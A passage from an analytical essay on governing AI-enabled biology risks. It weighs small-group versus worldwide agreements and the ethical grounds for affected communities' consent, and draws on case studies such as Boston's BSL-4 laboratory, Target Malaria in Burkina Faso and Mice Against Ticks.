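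The choice between a small-group agreement and a worldwide one depends on how many suppliers each covers, how soon its rules take effect, and how many people switch to suppliers outside it. Suppose a small group whose members have 80% of the suppliers of a risky tool can agree on rules after one year, while a worldwide agreement would cover 95% but take five years. One way to compare them over a decade is to multiply the share of suppliers covered by the years the rules are in force. The small group scores 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the worldwide agreement scores 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. If half the people the small group would have stopped go to suppliers outside it, its score falls to 3.6.

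| Approach | Score if nobody switches supplier | Score if half switch |
|---|---|---|
| Small group only | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Worldwide agreement only | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Small group first, worldwide agreement in year 5 | 7.95 | 6.35 |
| Small group first, worldwide agreement in year 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

(The example assumes that a worldwide agreement leaves too few suppliers outside for switching to matter.)

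Acting first in a small group and widening the agreement later scores highest in both columns. But if the small group's head start annoys other countries enough to delay the worldwide agreement by three years, and half the people switch, the result is slightly worse than waiting for everyone. The Australia Group's experience suggests this risk is real. A small group could reduce it by inviting affected countries to help write the first draft, setting a review date, and letting any country that meets the same standards join.

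Negotiations can be slow for reasons other than the number of countries involved. The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed because of one very powerful member. If the main AI powers disagree, a small group that includes them could also deadlock, and a group that excludes them would have little to regulate.

The case for letting a small group of countries set the rules seems good for urgent limits on the most dangerous tools, which only a few countries make. The case is much weaker for rules on sharing pathogen data, checking DNA orders and running laboratories safely, because those rules fail wherever governments don't carry them out.

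### Does a government speak for its people?

Even a treaty that includes every country gives each government one seat, regardless of how many people it governs or how it treats them. The UN estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people, more than the population of the European Union. The EU and its 27 countries all belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and each can object to a decision, but Indigenous peoples have no seat of their own among the members.

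A government may also disagree with the people it represents. For example, it may want investment from a biotechnology company while a community near the planned test site wants to refuse the test. Giving poorer countries more seats where rules are made would not necessarily help that community.

The wording on consent leaves governments considerable discretion. In 2018, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that communities' consent "might be warranted" before the release of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. They also called on governments to consider a release only after seeking or obtaining, where appropriate, the consent or the "approval and involvement" of affected communities. A government might therefore argue that seeking consent was enough. The 2026 Nairobi draft includes consent among the principles of a voluntary plan for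 training and sharing technology. But it applies "in accordance with national priorities and circumstances", and a footnote allows consent to mean "approval and involvement" instead. Either phrase could allow a government to avoid giving a community a veto.

A formal seat can also give a government less influence than it appears to. Negotiating groups often meet at the same time, so a two-person delegation has to miss some of them, and the final session in Yerevan lasted nearly 12 hours, according to Carbon Brief. In an analysis for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Mirna Inés Fernández writes that on the hardest issues, such as money, the Armenian hosts based their compromises on closed-door talks among ministers. Observers couldn't propose wording in those talks.

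Government seats are still useful. A health minister can demand vaccines or better hospitals in a way that a village can't, and a country with no seat can't pass on its people's concerns at all. Community seats also have problems, because somebody has to decide which communities count as affected and who can speak for them.

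## Why should affected people have a say, and who may speak for them?

People usually give one of four reasons why a company or government shouldn't decide for a community without asking its residents, even if it has studied their needs and could decide sensibly: nobody should have to run a serious risk for others' benefit without some form of agreement; those affected by a decision should share in making it; local people know things that experts miss; and people distrust and disobey rules made without them. Some of these reasons support asking residents for their views, while others support giving them power over the decision.

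### Agreeing to a risk

The argument from agreement has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, although a good enough reason can override it.
2. A benefit to somebody else isn't a good enough reason on its own.
3. AI-enabled biology puts some people at risk mainly for the benefit of others.
4. Whoever creates that risk therefore needs a further justification, and the obvious one is that the people at risk have agreed to it.

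*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) uses a gas leak at a factory to show why adding up harms isn't enough. One repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than ten, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

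Requiring everyone's agreement would bring society to a halt, because any one person could stop the neighbours from driving or burning coal. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, also concludes that actual consent is impossible for decisions that affect large numbers of people, and turns instead to what a reasonable person would agree to.

Hansson's solution is to judge the whole pattern of risks and benefits. On this view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can pass this test because most people gain from a system that lets everyone drive. AI-enabled biology fails it in the hypothetical Region B, where it causes a net loss of 40 lives per million people each year. If Region A shared enough medicine to save 60 lives per million in Region B instead of 10, Region B would have a net gain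 of 10. But Region A would still have a net gain of 75, so the system might work to Region B's advantage without being equitable.

This answers the objection, but Hansson's test supports a fair share more clearly than it supports a say. The argument for a say also needs the premise that people can reasonably disagree about how much risk a benefit is worth, and that outsiders have no right to decide this for them.

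### The case of high-risk pathogen research

That premise comes from the ethics of gain-of-function research. In 2014, after laboratory accidents and a dispute over bird flu experiments, the US government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. Some critics of this work applied rules from medical research to it. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code. Under the Code, an experiment that risks lives must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide.

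NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis for the board advising the government on what to fund. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, proposed eight criteria:

- **Research imperative:** how important the question is.
- **Proportionality:** how likely the study is to answer it and bring benefits that outweigh the risks.
- **Minimisation of risks:** whether a safer study would do as well, and whether the researchers have taken reasonable precautions.
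- **Manageability of risks:** how well people could control the damage if something went wrong.
- **Justice:** how fairly the benefits and burdens fall.
- **Good governance:** how well the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk.
- **Evidence:** how much is known about all of the above.
- **International outlook:** how far other countries accept the research and have taken part in the decision.

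A study is less just if its risks fall mainly on people with weak health care, if those people are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody would compensate them for harm. Selgelid concludes that wealthy countries that fund such research should protect vulnerable people, share the benefits and pay compensation, both at home and abroad.

Selgelid accepts that nobody could get consent from every person at risk. Instead, he suggests seeking a community's consent through deliberative democracy, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before a decision. Experts can estimate deaths, but their estimates don't show how to weigh lives against knowledge or how cautious to be about an unlikely catastrophe.

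Selgelid's criteria are sliding scales, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This is realistic, but it gives nobody a veto, so an important enough study could go ahead even if its risks fell on people who had objected and would gain nothing. Selgelid would also deal with risks abroad through engagement between countries, which could leave people in Region B relying on a government that may not share their views.

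The US has since relied on narrower groups, whose review does not amount to a community's consent. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) explains that the May 2025 executive order gave research institutions' own biosafety committees a central role in spotting and reporting dangerous work. Previously, a multidisciplinary federal board that included a bioethicist reviewed the riskiest proposals.

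AI also makes Selgelid's approach harder to apply. A pathogen experiment has a plan, and its funder can refuse to pay for it. A biological AI model may have thousands of users, so the public would have to deliberate about its release and who may use it before anyone knew what most of the experiments would be.

### Sharing in the decision

The second argument rests on the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray define in *The All-Affected Principle* as the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. If everyone's interests matter equally, people need some influence over those who have power over their interests, so that they can protect themselves. Otherwise they depend on the decision-maker's goodwill. National elections give people that influence only over their own government.

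Robert Dahl, an American political theorist, called the principle that affected people should have a say probably the "best general principle of inclusion", then pointed out its awkward results. Every decision would need its own electorate, people who paid more tax might deserve more votes, and Latin Americans could claim a vote in US elections. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) argues that the principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on what people decide, which depends on who gets to decide. Including everyone whom any possible decision might affect avoids this circularity, but could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

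Goodin accepts that conclusion as an ideal. In a later article, *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that democracy needs limits on what people may vote about, but not on who may vote. A more practical reply is that people can have influence without having an equal vote. Fung and Gray list other forms of influence, including a right to speak and a duty on decision-makers to examine the effects on outsiders. People with more at stake could also have more influence, much as parents do in a school's parent-teacher association.

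The case for giving affected people a direct say is strongest where they lack other protections. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, observes that the public is most vulnerable to aviation failures, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them. Flying is very safe even though passengers have no direct say in aircraft design. However, passengers can refuse to fly, sue the airline or vote out a government that supervises it badly. People in Region B have no equivalent protections against a foreign AI developer. Good regulation with a right to compensation could meet much of their need for a direct say.

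### Knowledge that experts lack

A more modest argument, from local knowledge, is that including local people should lead to better decisions, because whether a safeguard works depends partly on everyday details, many of which they know and outsiders often don't. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from India, where several people may share one device. Data that seem to describe one person may then describe a whole family, which distorts fairness tests designed for Western countries.

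However, a company could learn this from a survey without giving the respondents any power. Knowing how a village shares its phones also doesn't help anyone assess the risks of a virus. On its own, this argument justifies only consultation.

The objection does justify doing the consultation well. Whoever writes a survey chooses the questions, and a farmer has little reason to report dead chickens to an outsider who might close the market. Experts are also less reliable than the objection assumes. In the gain-of-function dispute, one estimate put the chance of each laboratory causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. Ron Fouchier, who had run one of the bird flu experiments, calculated that his own precautions would reduce the chance to once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Villagers couldn't have judged which was right,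 but they would have had good reason not to trust their lives to the lower one. Hansson observes that the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everybody else.

### Trust and cooperation

Many safety rules depend on the cooperation of those who could easily ignore them, such as a technician who has an accident or a country that finds a new virus. People tend to cooperate more with an authority they consider rightful, and having a say can help them see it that way. In 2007, for example, Indonesia refused to send flu samples because it considered the rules unfair, although its complaint was about vaccines at least as much as about who wrote the rules.

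If the only goal were to build trust, though, an advertising campaign might work just as well. Participation can also reduce trust, since people who give up their time for a consultation that changes nothing may end up more suspicious than if nobody had asked them.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a partial answer. It defines legitimacy as the public's judgement that someone is using power rightfully. It argues that participation helps only if people find their representatives credible, can understand the reasons for a decision, and have a way to get it changed, none of which an advertising campaign provides. Unlike the argument from agreement, this is a prediction about behaviour, so it could be wrong. The best test is the record of real consultations.

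### When everyone is affected

A pandemic could reach almost anyone, so all four arguments seem to give all of humanity a say, which is hard to act on. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) criticizes a book on AI governance for using the word "we" more than 400 times, which hides how unequal the power of states and companies is. The word "humanity" can hide these inequalities just as much.

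Suppose a laboratory in a coastal city uses a biological AI model in vaccine research on a dangerous virus. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that the virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Four groups might claim a say:

| Group | People | Share infected in a pandemic | Deaths among the infected | Expected deaths per year | Share of the model's virus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City with the laboratory | 2 million | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 5% |
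| Large, distant country | 200 million | 40% | 0.5% | 400 | 10% |
| Poor rural district | 1 million | 50% | 2% | 10 | 0% |
| Small country that monitors viruses | 10 million | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | 60% |

The large country ranks first by total expected harm, but the rural district ranks first by vulnerability, because an infected person there is four times as likely to die. The city ranks first by location, and the small country by contribution of data. The disputed chance of an escape doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every group's expected deaths by the same factor.

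Giving influence in proportion to harm doesn't settle the matter either, because it can let one group outvote all the others. If the four groups shared 100 seats according to total expected deaths, the large country would get 92 and the rural district two. If they shared them according to expected deaths per million people, the district would get 59, although it has less than 0.5% of the population.

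Each way of narrowing also has a practical problem. Expected harm favours large countries, which already have the most influence. Vulnerability picks out the people with the most to lose, but they often live where death records are worst. Location is easy to check and suits accidents whose damage stays local, like the *Brucella* leak in Lanzhou, but it leaves out most of a pandemic's victims. Contributing data is a different sort of claim. *The Right to AI* (2025) treats producing data as one of four grounds for participation, but people can supply data without facing any special danger, and the rural district supplied none.

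It therefore makes more sense to match the group to the decision. The city should have the most say over where the laboratory goes and how it warns its neighbours. The small country should have the most say over how developers use its data. Vulnerable groups should have reserved seats when governments decide who gets vaccines first. Everyone has a stake in whether the research is done at all, so representation should be widest for that decision, with a guaranteed minimum for small groups at high risk.

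### Choosing who speaks

Even the rural district has a million people, too many to attend a meeting. They could elect community representatives and vote out any who serve them badly. But an ethnic group with 60% of the votes may win every seat, and few candidates will campaign on a rare event like a laboratory accident.

Appointment is quicker and can bring in somebody with useful experience, such as a nurse who has worked through an epidemic. But officials or companies may appoint people who agree with them. Chan, Okolo and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral credit merely because somebody took part.

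Selection by lot makes it harder to pack a panel with friends, but it can still leave people out by chance. If a minority makes up 5% of a district, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of its members. Organisers can prevent this by drawing separately from each group, but they must first decide which groups matter. Some of those invited will also refuse, often because they can't afford time off work. Voters also have no way to remove panel members.

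By custom, the people who speak for a community are those it already recognises, such as elders or a traditional council. They may have more local authority than any panel set up by outsiders. But custom can exclude women or young people. And if two leaders both claim to speak for the community, a company may prefer to recognise the one who consents.

Campaign groups often speak for affected people without any of these mandates. These groups can raise a neglected problem, but a government shouldn't treat their support as a community's consent.

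No method produces a single view that represents the whole community. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports studies in Montreal in which small groups of residents judged street scenes. Structured discussion brought them closer together on some questions, but real disagreements remained. A whole district is unlikely to agree about a virus laboratory if small groups can't fully agree about a street. Representatives should therefore report how opinion divides as well as what the majority wants. Combining methods also helps. For example, a panel chosen by lot could question an elected or customary leader in public.

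### From information to a veto

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in city planning, published a ladder with eight rungs. Arnstein called the bottom two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Applied to the laboratory's neighbours, it looks like this:

| Rung | What it would mean for the neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | The laboratory picks friendly residents to endorse its plan |
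| 2. Therapy | It treats their objections as fears to cure |
| 3. Informing | It tells them what it will do |
| 4. Consultation | It asks for their views and may ignore them |
| 5. Placation | They get a few committee seats and can be outvoted |
| 6. Partnership | They negotiate and share decisions with the laboratory |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold a majority or a veto on some decisions |
| 8. Citizen control | They run the project |

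Free, prior and informed consent belongs on the seventh rung because it includes a right to refuse. The paid community bodies proposed in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also belong there, since they would have authority over what developers of high-risk systems test and when they may release those systems.

The ladder makes it easy to spot a consultation presented as shared power, but a higher rung isn't always better. If the city controlled the laboratory, its residents might accept a risky experiment for the sake of jobs, even though nearly all the expected deaths would be elsewhere. A local veto is easier to justify because refusing the laboratory imposes no new danger on others, though it may deprive them of a vaccine. For risks that cross borders, partnership among several groups seems fairer than control by any one of them.

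### Too technical, too dangerous, too slow

Residents don't need to understand a virus to say whether they would accept a 0.1% yearly chance of an outbreak in return for guaranteed vaccines. Some other questions about biological AI are too technical for the public, such as whether a laboratory's air filters work. But Resnik (2024) argues in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* that even biosafety, which people often assume is purely technical, raises ethical questions about how to assess, manage and distribute risk. A greater worry than residents' lack of technical knowledge is that whoever explains the figures can influence their answer. A 0.1% yearly chance is also about a 2% chance over 20 years, which may sound much worse, so residents should hear both figures and be able to get a second opinion.

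The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to giving affected people a say. Selgelid doubts that reviewing gain-of-function protocols in public is wise, because it could spread dangerous information. But people can debate how much risk to accept, who should pay compensation and where a laboratory should go without seeing a protocol. If a decision depends on a dangerous detail, a few trusted representatives could examine it in private. Organisers shouldn't be the only judges of what is too dangerous to share, because they could use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts.

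The last objection is that AI develops too fast for public consultation. In an outbreak, officials may have only hours to act, and the public can at best agree the rules beforehand and review the decisions afterwards. For slower decisions, Chesterman describes a familiar dilemma in which change is easy early on, when the risks are unclear, and becomes harder as they become clearer. People therefore have most influence if they take part while the risks are still unclear.

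Waiting also harms some people more than others. Suppose a three-month consultation delayed every effect of AI-enabled biology in the two hypothetical regions. For every million people, Region A would lose 25 lives because medicines arrived late and avoid about 6 expected outbreak deaths, while Region B would lose 2.5 lives and avoid 12.5 expected deaths. The delay would have much smaller effects if a rival developer released the same technology anyway. Otherwise, people in Region A would have good reason to say that there was no time to consult, while Region B would be better off for the wait.

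## What happened when communities were consulted about risky biology?

Consultations about risky biology have led to better safety studies, more open records and, in one case, a different design for an engineered mouse. They have rarely given residents the power to refuse a project, and local consent hasn't always been enough to keep one going. Villages in Burkina Faso agreed to a release of engineered mosquitoes in 2025, but the national government ended the project 11 days after the release.

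These projects are the closest precedents, even though none depended on AI, because in each one people outside the research team were asked to judge a biological risk that specialists would create.

### Outsiders on American biosafety committees

Since 1976, American institutions that receive NIH money for genetic engineering have had to set up an institutional biosafety committee to oversee the experiments. Resnik explains that a committee needs at least five members, at least two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. The rule is a condition of funding and not a law, so the main penalty for breaking it is losing NIH money.

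The institution chooses the committee's outside members without involving its neighbours. On a committee of five, the three insiders can outvote the two outside members.

Early evidence on outside members of biosafety committees was fairly encouraging. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) reports a survey of 312 committee chairs, of whom 261 replied. About 70% said that outside members raised the community's concerns, and 76% would have kept them even without the rule requiring them. But 54% did not think these members were a valuable way to tell the community about the research. GAO surveyed chairs, who had some interest in a favorable report, and not residents. It also found that genetic engineering was the most common background among the outside members.

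In 2004, Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group, asked 390 institutional biosafety committees for their minutes, which NIH required them to share. Many refused, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), and Hammond recalls that one university working on bioweapons agents had no record of its committee ever meeting. When Undark's reporter asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes in 2021, none supplied any within six weeks, though five eventually did or said they would.

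Undark also found that community members were often scientists or biosafety experts themselves. Their expertise can be very useful. At Columbia University, a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study two dangerous coronaviruses had good enough procedures to keep them apart. A neighbour without that experience might not have thought to ask. But a researcher from another institution may know no better than the insiders how much risk the neighbourhood would accept.

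People without scientific training can contribute by asking practical questions. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for Community Representatives* (2023), written for committee members in the Massachusetts city where Harvard and MIT are based, advises them not to "get lost in the science". It suggests asking who trains the staff, whether many are leaving, and what would happen in a power cut. It also tells members to notice whether anyone else on the committee is asking hard questions.

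Companies now run some committees as a business. By 2022, three companies ran more than 1,000 in total, mostly for biotechnology firms and clinics. One paid members about $150 a meeting. NIH (2011) requires such committees to include two people who can represent the community around the research site, even if the company running the committee is based elsewhere. A company whose committees often refused approval could lose customers, although one of the firms told Undark that members' pay doesn't depend on their decisions.

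The number of outsiders on a biosafety committee doesn't measure their influence. *Institutional biosafety committees and the public stewardship of bioscience research* (2014), a doctoral study, found that outsiders tended to make up a larger share of these committees in places without a local law on this research. Cambridge, which has such a law, offers free training to community members and has a city committee that reviews research. Two trained representatives may give a resident there more influence than three untrained ones give a resident elsewhere.

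### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Secrecy should now be less of a problem. According to Howard University's *NIH NOT-OD-25-082 Guidance June 1, 2025*, NIH would from that date publish the membership of every active registered committee and expect institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online.

NIH proposed a larger reform in August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the current guidelines and cover natural microbes that cause human disease as well as engineered ones. The policy would keep the two outside members, with votes, and require institutions to publish accident reports. Institutions could still choose whether to open meetings to the public.

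One proposed change could weaken the outsiders' role. A single member can't now approve a project on the committee's behalf. The draft rules would allow this for several kinds of research, including work with natural microbes in the second of four risk groups, according to a comparison with the old rules by NIH (2026). The full committee would get a report at its next meeting. This would free time for more dangerous projects, but the community's representatives might not hear about an approval until it was too late to vote.

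ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, wants more local control over who fills the community seats. It says that too few people are willing to serve because of limits on how far members can live from the institution and concerns about apparent conflicts of interest. The shortage may be real, but someone who lives an hour away would hardly be part of the community around the institution.

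Community members have a weaker position in the review of the most dangerous work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, requires an extra review of federally funded projects that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Institutions must set up a review panel of at least five people with life sciences expertise. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it, and it suggests that panel members sign non-disclosure agreements. A resident on the panel might therefore learn about a serious risk and be unable to tell the people they represent.

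### Boston's high-containment laboratory

In 2003, Boston University won a federal grant for a laboratory in the city's South End that would study Ebola and other dangerous pathogens at BSL-4, the highest level of containment. Many residents there and in neighbouring Roxbury opposed it. They objected that the area was crowded and less affluent than other parts of the city, according to *Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab* (2006). The Scientist's *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes* also describes their fear that ordinary couriers would drive samples of incurable diseases through their streets.

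Residents could comment on official studies of the risk and go to court if they thought the studies were inadequate, but they had no vote on the site. Ten residents challenged the project under state law, and opponents also sued NIH in federal court.

The state case succeeded. In August 2006, a judge found that the environmental report had failed to consider a worst case involving a contagious pathogen. The university said construction would continue. In December 2007, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, upheld the residents' challenge in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), named after Klare Allen, one of the residents. According to *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary* (2008), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the court overturned the state's approval of the report because the report did not properly analyse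 the damage from a worst-case release and did not consider other locations. The firm calls the ruling unusual because courts normally give the official in charge a lot of discretion.

NIH had meanwhile drafted a further risk assessment, and the state asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check it. In its 2007 report, *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments*, the council called the draft "not sound and credible" and found weaknesses similar to those the court found, in both the worst-case scenarios and the comparison of sites.

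The council also commended NIH for working with the community to choose which pathogens to study, but criticized the resulting selection. Residents were understandably worried about diseases like Ebola, which are often fatal and were the reason for the BSL-4 laboratory. But a less deadly disease that spreads through the air could infect many more people. NIH could perhaps have avoided the problem by having residents choose some of the pathogens and epidemiologists add any important ones that were missing.

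NIH started again with a panel of outside experts, and the council repeatedly criticized the new work. As late as September 2010, the council said it could not endorse the sample analyses as scientifically sound. The final assessment, in July 2012, covered 13 pathogens and ran to about 2,000 pages with its appendices. It considered more than 300 possible accidents and attacks before concentrating on a handful, including a needle injury, an earthquake and a plane crash.

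The assessment concluded that an infection spreading from the laboratory was unlikely during its planned 50-year life. Jaffe, in *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*, defended the project against a proposed city ban on BSL-4 work and gave the figures. For pneumonic plague, the most likely disease to spread, the estimate was one such event every 518 to 18,000 years. Over 50 years, that is a chance of between about 0.3% and 9%:

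*chance of at least one event in 50 years = 1 − e^(−50 ÷ average years between events)*

Jaffe, a lawyer for the university, described the risk of even one public infection as somewhere between extremely low and "not remotely possible". That is a reasonable description of a 0.3% risk, but many people living next to the laboratory would not describe a 9% risk that way, even if they accepted every number in the assessment. Most such events would presumably infect only a few people.

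The university also overstated the council's approval. A university official said in Boston University's *NIH* that the council had labelled the assessment "scientifically sound". In its last letter, from December 2011, the council wrote more cautiously that the nearly finished draft was "closer to reaching its goal" of being sound, generally addressed the earlier concerns and needed no further advice from the council.

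The state accepted the new report in March 2013, and a federal judge ruled for NIH that September. The judge pointed out that the pathogens in the study that spread most easily through the air did not require BSL-4, and that 11 laboratories in the Boston area already worked at BSL-3. Boston's public health commission gave the last approval for BSL-4 research in December 2017, 14 years after the grant.

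The residents did not stop the laboratory, but they probably made it safer, or at least much better understood. Boston now requires a city committee to approve all BSL-3 and BSL-4 research, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. By 2022 the council had never used that power. The university also posts its own committee's minutes online. Its head of research compliance, Kate Mellouk, told Undark that the local rules don't necessarily make anyone safer and can frustrate scientists. A city health official replied that local inspections give more assurance than federal oversight alone.

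In 2022, scientists at the university drew international criticism for making a hybrid coronavirus. The university replied that its own committee and the city had approved the work. People in other countries had no representative in either decision, though they would have shared the risk of a pandemic.

### Engineered mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is a research group led by Imperial College London and funded mostly by the Gates Foundation. It wants to reduce malaria by shrinking the populations of mosquitoes that carry it. One approach is to engineer males whose offspring are mostly male, since only females bite. The group eventually plans to add a gene drive so the change spreads through wild mosquitoes on its own. It began in Burkina Faso with mosquitoes that had no gene drive, and released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana in 2019.

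A villager can refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their home, but can't opt out of a release. Target Malaria therefore sought a collective agreement from each village for releases, and individual consent for some of its other work. In principle, a village could refuse. Target Malaria reports that the communities at its field sites agreed to the 2025 releases. It doesn't explain in its announcement who spoke for each village or what happened to any objections.

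The project also had the national approvals it needed, but they did not protect it for long:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The national biosafety agency authorised the release |
| 15 July | The environment ministry gave its approval |
| 11 August | The team released the mosquitoes |
| 18 August | The authorities suspended the project and sealed its facilities |
| 22 August | The research ministry ended all its activities |

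The research ministry ended a project that the biosafety agency it supervises had authorised six weeks earlier. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the release took place in the village of Souroukoudingan and that the ministry promised to destroy the remaining samples.

The government did not clearly explain its decision. Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*, links it to a campaign by local anti-Western activists and to the politics of the military government, which has broken with France and moved closer to Russia. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest of several non-governmental organisations that the country's rulers have put under pressure. The project's mostly foreign funding made it an easy target, even though a Burkinabe scientist, Abdoulaye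 Diabaté, led the local team of about 45 people.

The African Centre for Biodiversity, the South African campaign group, accused the project of using intimidation, fear and false promises to get consent. It made the accusation in an introduction to a statement by the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (2025), a group of Burkinabe organisations, but gave no names, dates or examples there. In the statement, the coalition called malaria a national tragedy and welcomed the halt as a sign of respect for "citizens' choices".

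The country also had some reason to be wary. Farmers there had grown cotton engineered to resist insects, but cotton companies abandoned it after complaints about its fibre quality. Third World Network's *Horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment* (2024) lists this among the failures of engineered crops that poorer farmers have had to endure.

It is hard to judge from these accounts how freely the villages agreed, because Target Malaria had a strong interest in reporting consent and the campaigners had opposed the project for years. An independent survey of residents, including those who stayed away from the meetings, would have been far better evidence than either account. Neither Target Malaria's announcement nor the coalition's statement mentions anyone asking the villages whether the project should end.

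The people the mosquitoes might one day have protected from malaria had no say either. The 2025 release was a small experiment, so ending it probably caused few deaths directly. But if the method would eventually have worked, the delay could lead to many deaths, including in countries that had no part in the decision.

### What the 2018 wording on consent covers

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2018 decision on gene drives asks governments to seek or obtain communities' agreement, where appropriate, to the release of organisms with gene drives, even as an experiment. It would not have settled this dispute, because the mosquitoes in Burkina Faso had no gene drives.

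The decision also calls for a risk assessment of each case and measures to manage the risks. Its wording on consent covers communities that a release could "potentially" affect, which might be a very large group. A gene drive designed to spread could cross a border, so the agreement of one village, or even every village in one country, might not be enough.

The wording also protects a community that says no more than one that says yes. A government that follows it should hesitate before allowing a release that a village opposes, but can still end a project that a village wants.

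### Engineered mice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard

Lyme disease is common on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands in Massachusetts. Ticks often pick up the bacteria that cause it by feeding on white-footed mice, then infect people. In 2016, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, went to public meetings on the islands and proposed engineering mice that would be immune to the bacteria and pass the immunity on to their young. Fewer ticks would then carry the bacteria. The project became known as Mice Against Ticks.

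Esvelt went to the islands before his team had built the mice and asked residents what kind they would want, if any. They discussed whether the mice should resist the bacteria, the ticks or both. Steering committees of residents then helped guide the work. Anyone could come to the public meetings, so the people with the strongest feelings about ticks or genetic engineering may have had disproportionate influence.

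The residents changed the design. Many were uneasy about putting DNA from other species into wild animals, so the researchers agreed to use only DNA from white-footed mice if they could. This ruled out a gene drive, which needs genes from bacteria. Without one, the immunity would spread much less easily, so the team would have to release many more mice. It planned to release them in spring, when wild mice are scarcest, to keep the total from exceeding its usual autumn peak. In 2019, the team reported that residents had also pointed out possible ecological effects that it had missed.

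Esvelt promised to stop if islanders didn't want the mice. His promise came close to free, prior and informed consent, but it rested on the researchers' word, not on a legal right. State and federal regulators would also have to approve a release.

Most information about the process comes from the team, which wanted to show that this approach could succeed. The islands are also an unusually easy place to try it, because they have active local governments and the sea keeps the mice from spreading to neighbours who never agreed. Even there, it isn't obvious who should decide. Wealthy owners of summer houses might expect a say alongside year-round residents, and the Wampanoag Tribe on Martha's Vineyard has its own government, so a town meeting can't decide for the tribe.

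### Citizens' juries and similar panels

A citizens' jury brings together a small group who hear evidence, question experts and reach conclusions. In September 2022, a jury of 21 people met for four days at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge, England, to consider editing the genes of human embryos. British law bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The organisers asked the jury whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions.

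Seventeen jurors voted yes and four voted no. All of them had personal experience of genetic conditions, either as patients or as relatives, because the organisers wanted to hear from the people a change would affect most. The 81% in favour therefore doesn't estimate British public opinion. The vote also shows that affected people can disagree after hearing the same evidence. The jury could only advise, and the decision stayed with Parliament.

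Panels in Los Angeles and San Francisco discussed biobanks, which store people's samples and health data for research. *Community recommendations on biobank governance* reports consistent support for giving a community body a meaningful role in running biobanks. Nearly all participants wanted the body's members to reflect the diversity of the wider community. A few voted against some proposals because nobody had clearly defined "community", and some worried that people without scientific training would oversee research they didn't understand.

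These panels show that people can discuss difficult biology and reach clear recommendations within a few days. Neither panel dealt with dangerous pathogens or had to decide about a local project. People may be more willing to support research in general than to accept a laboratory near their homes.

### How early people were asked, and whether they could refuse

| Case | When people had a say | Could they refuse? | What national authorities could do |
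|---|---|---|---|
| US biosafety committees | Usually before each experiment | No, because insiders could outvote them | Rewrite the rules on community members |
| Boston laboratory | After the university had won the grant | No, but they could challenge the safety studies in court | Fund the laboratory despite local opposition |
| Target Malaria | After scientists had designed the mosquitoes | In principle, village by village | End the project despite local agreement |
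| Mice Against Ticks | Before the team had built the mice | Yes, if the researchers kept their promise | Block a release |
| UK embryo-editing jury | Before any change in the law | No, because it only advised | Ignore the advice |

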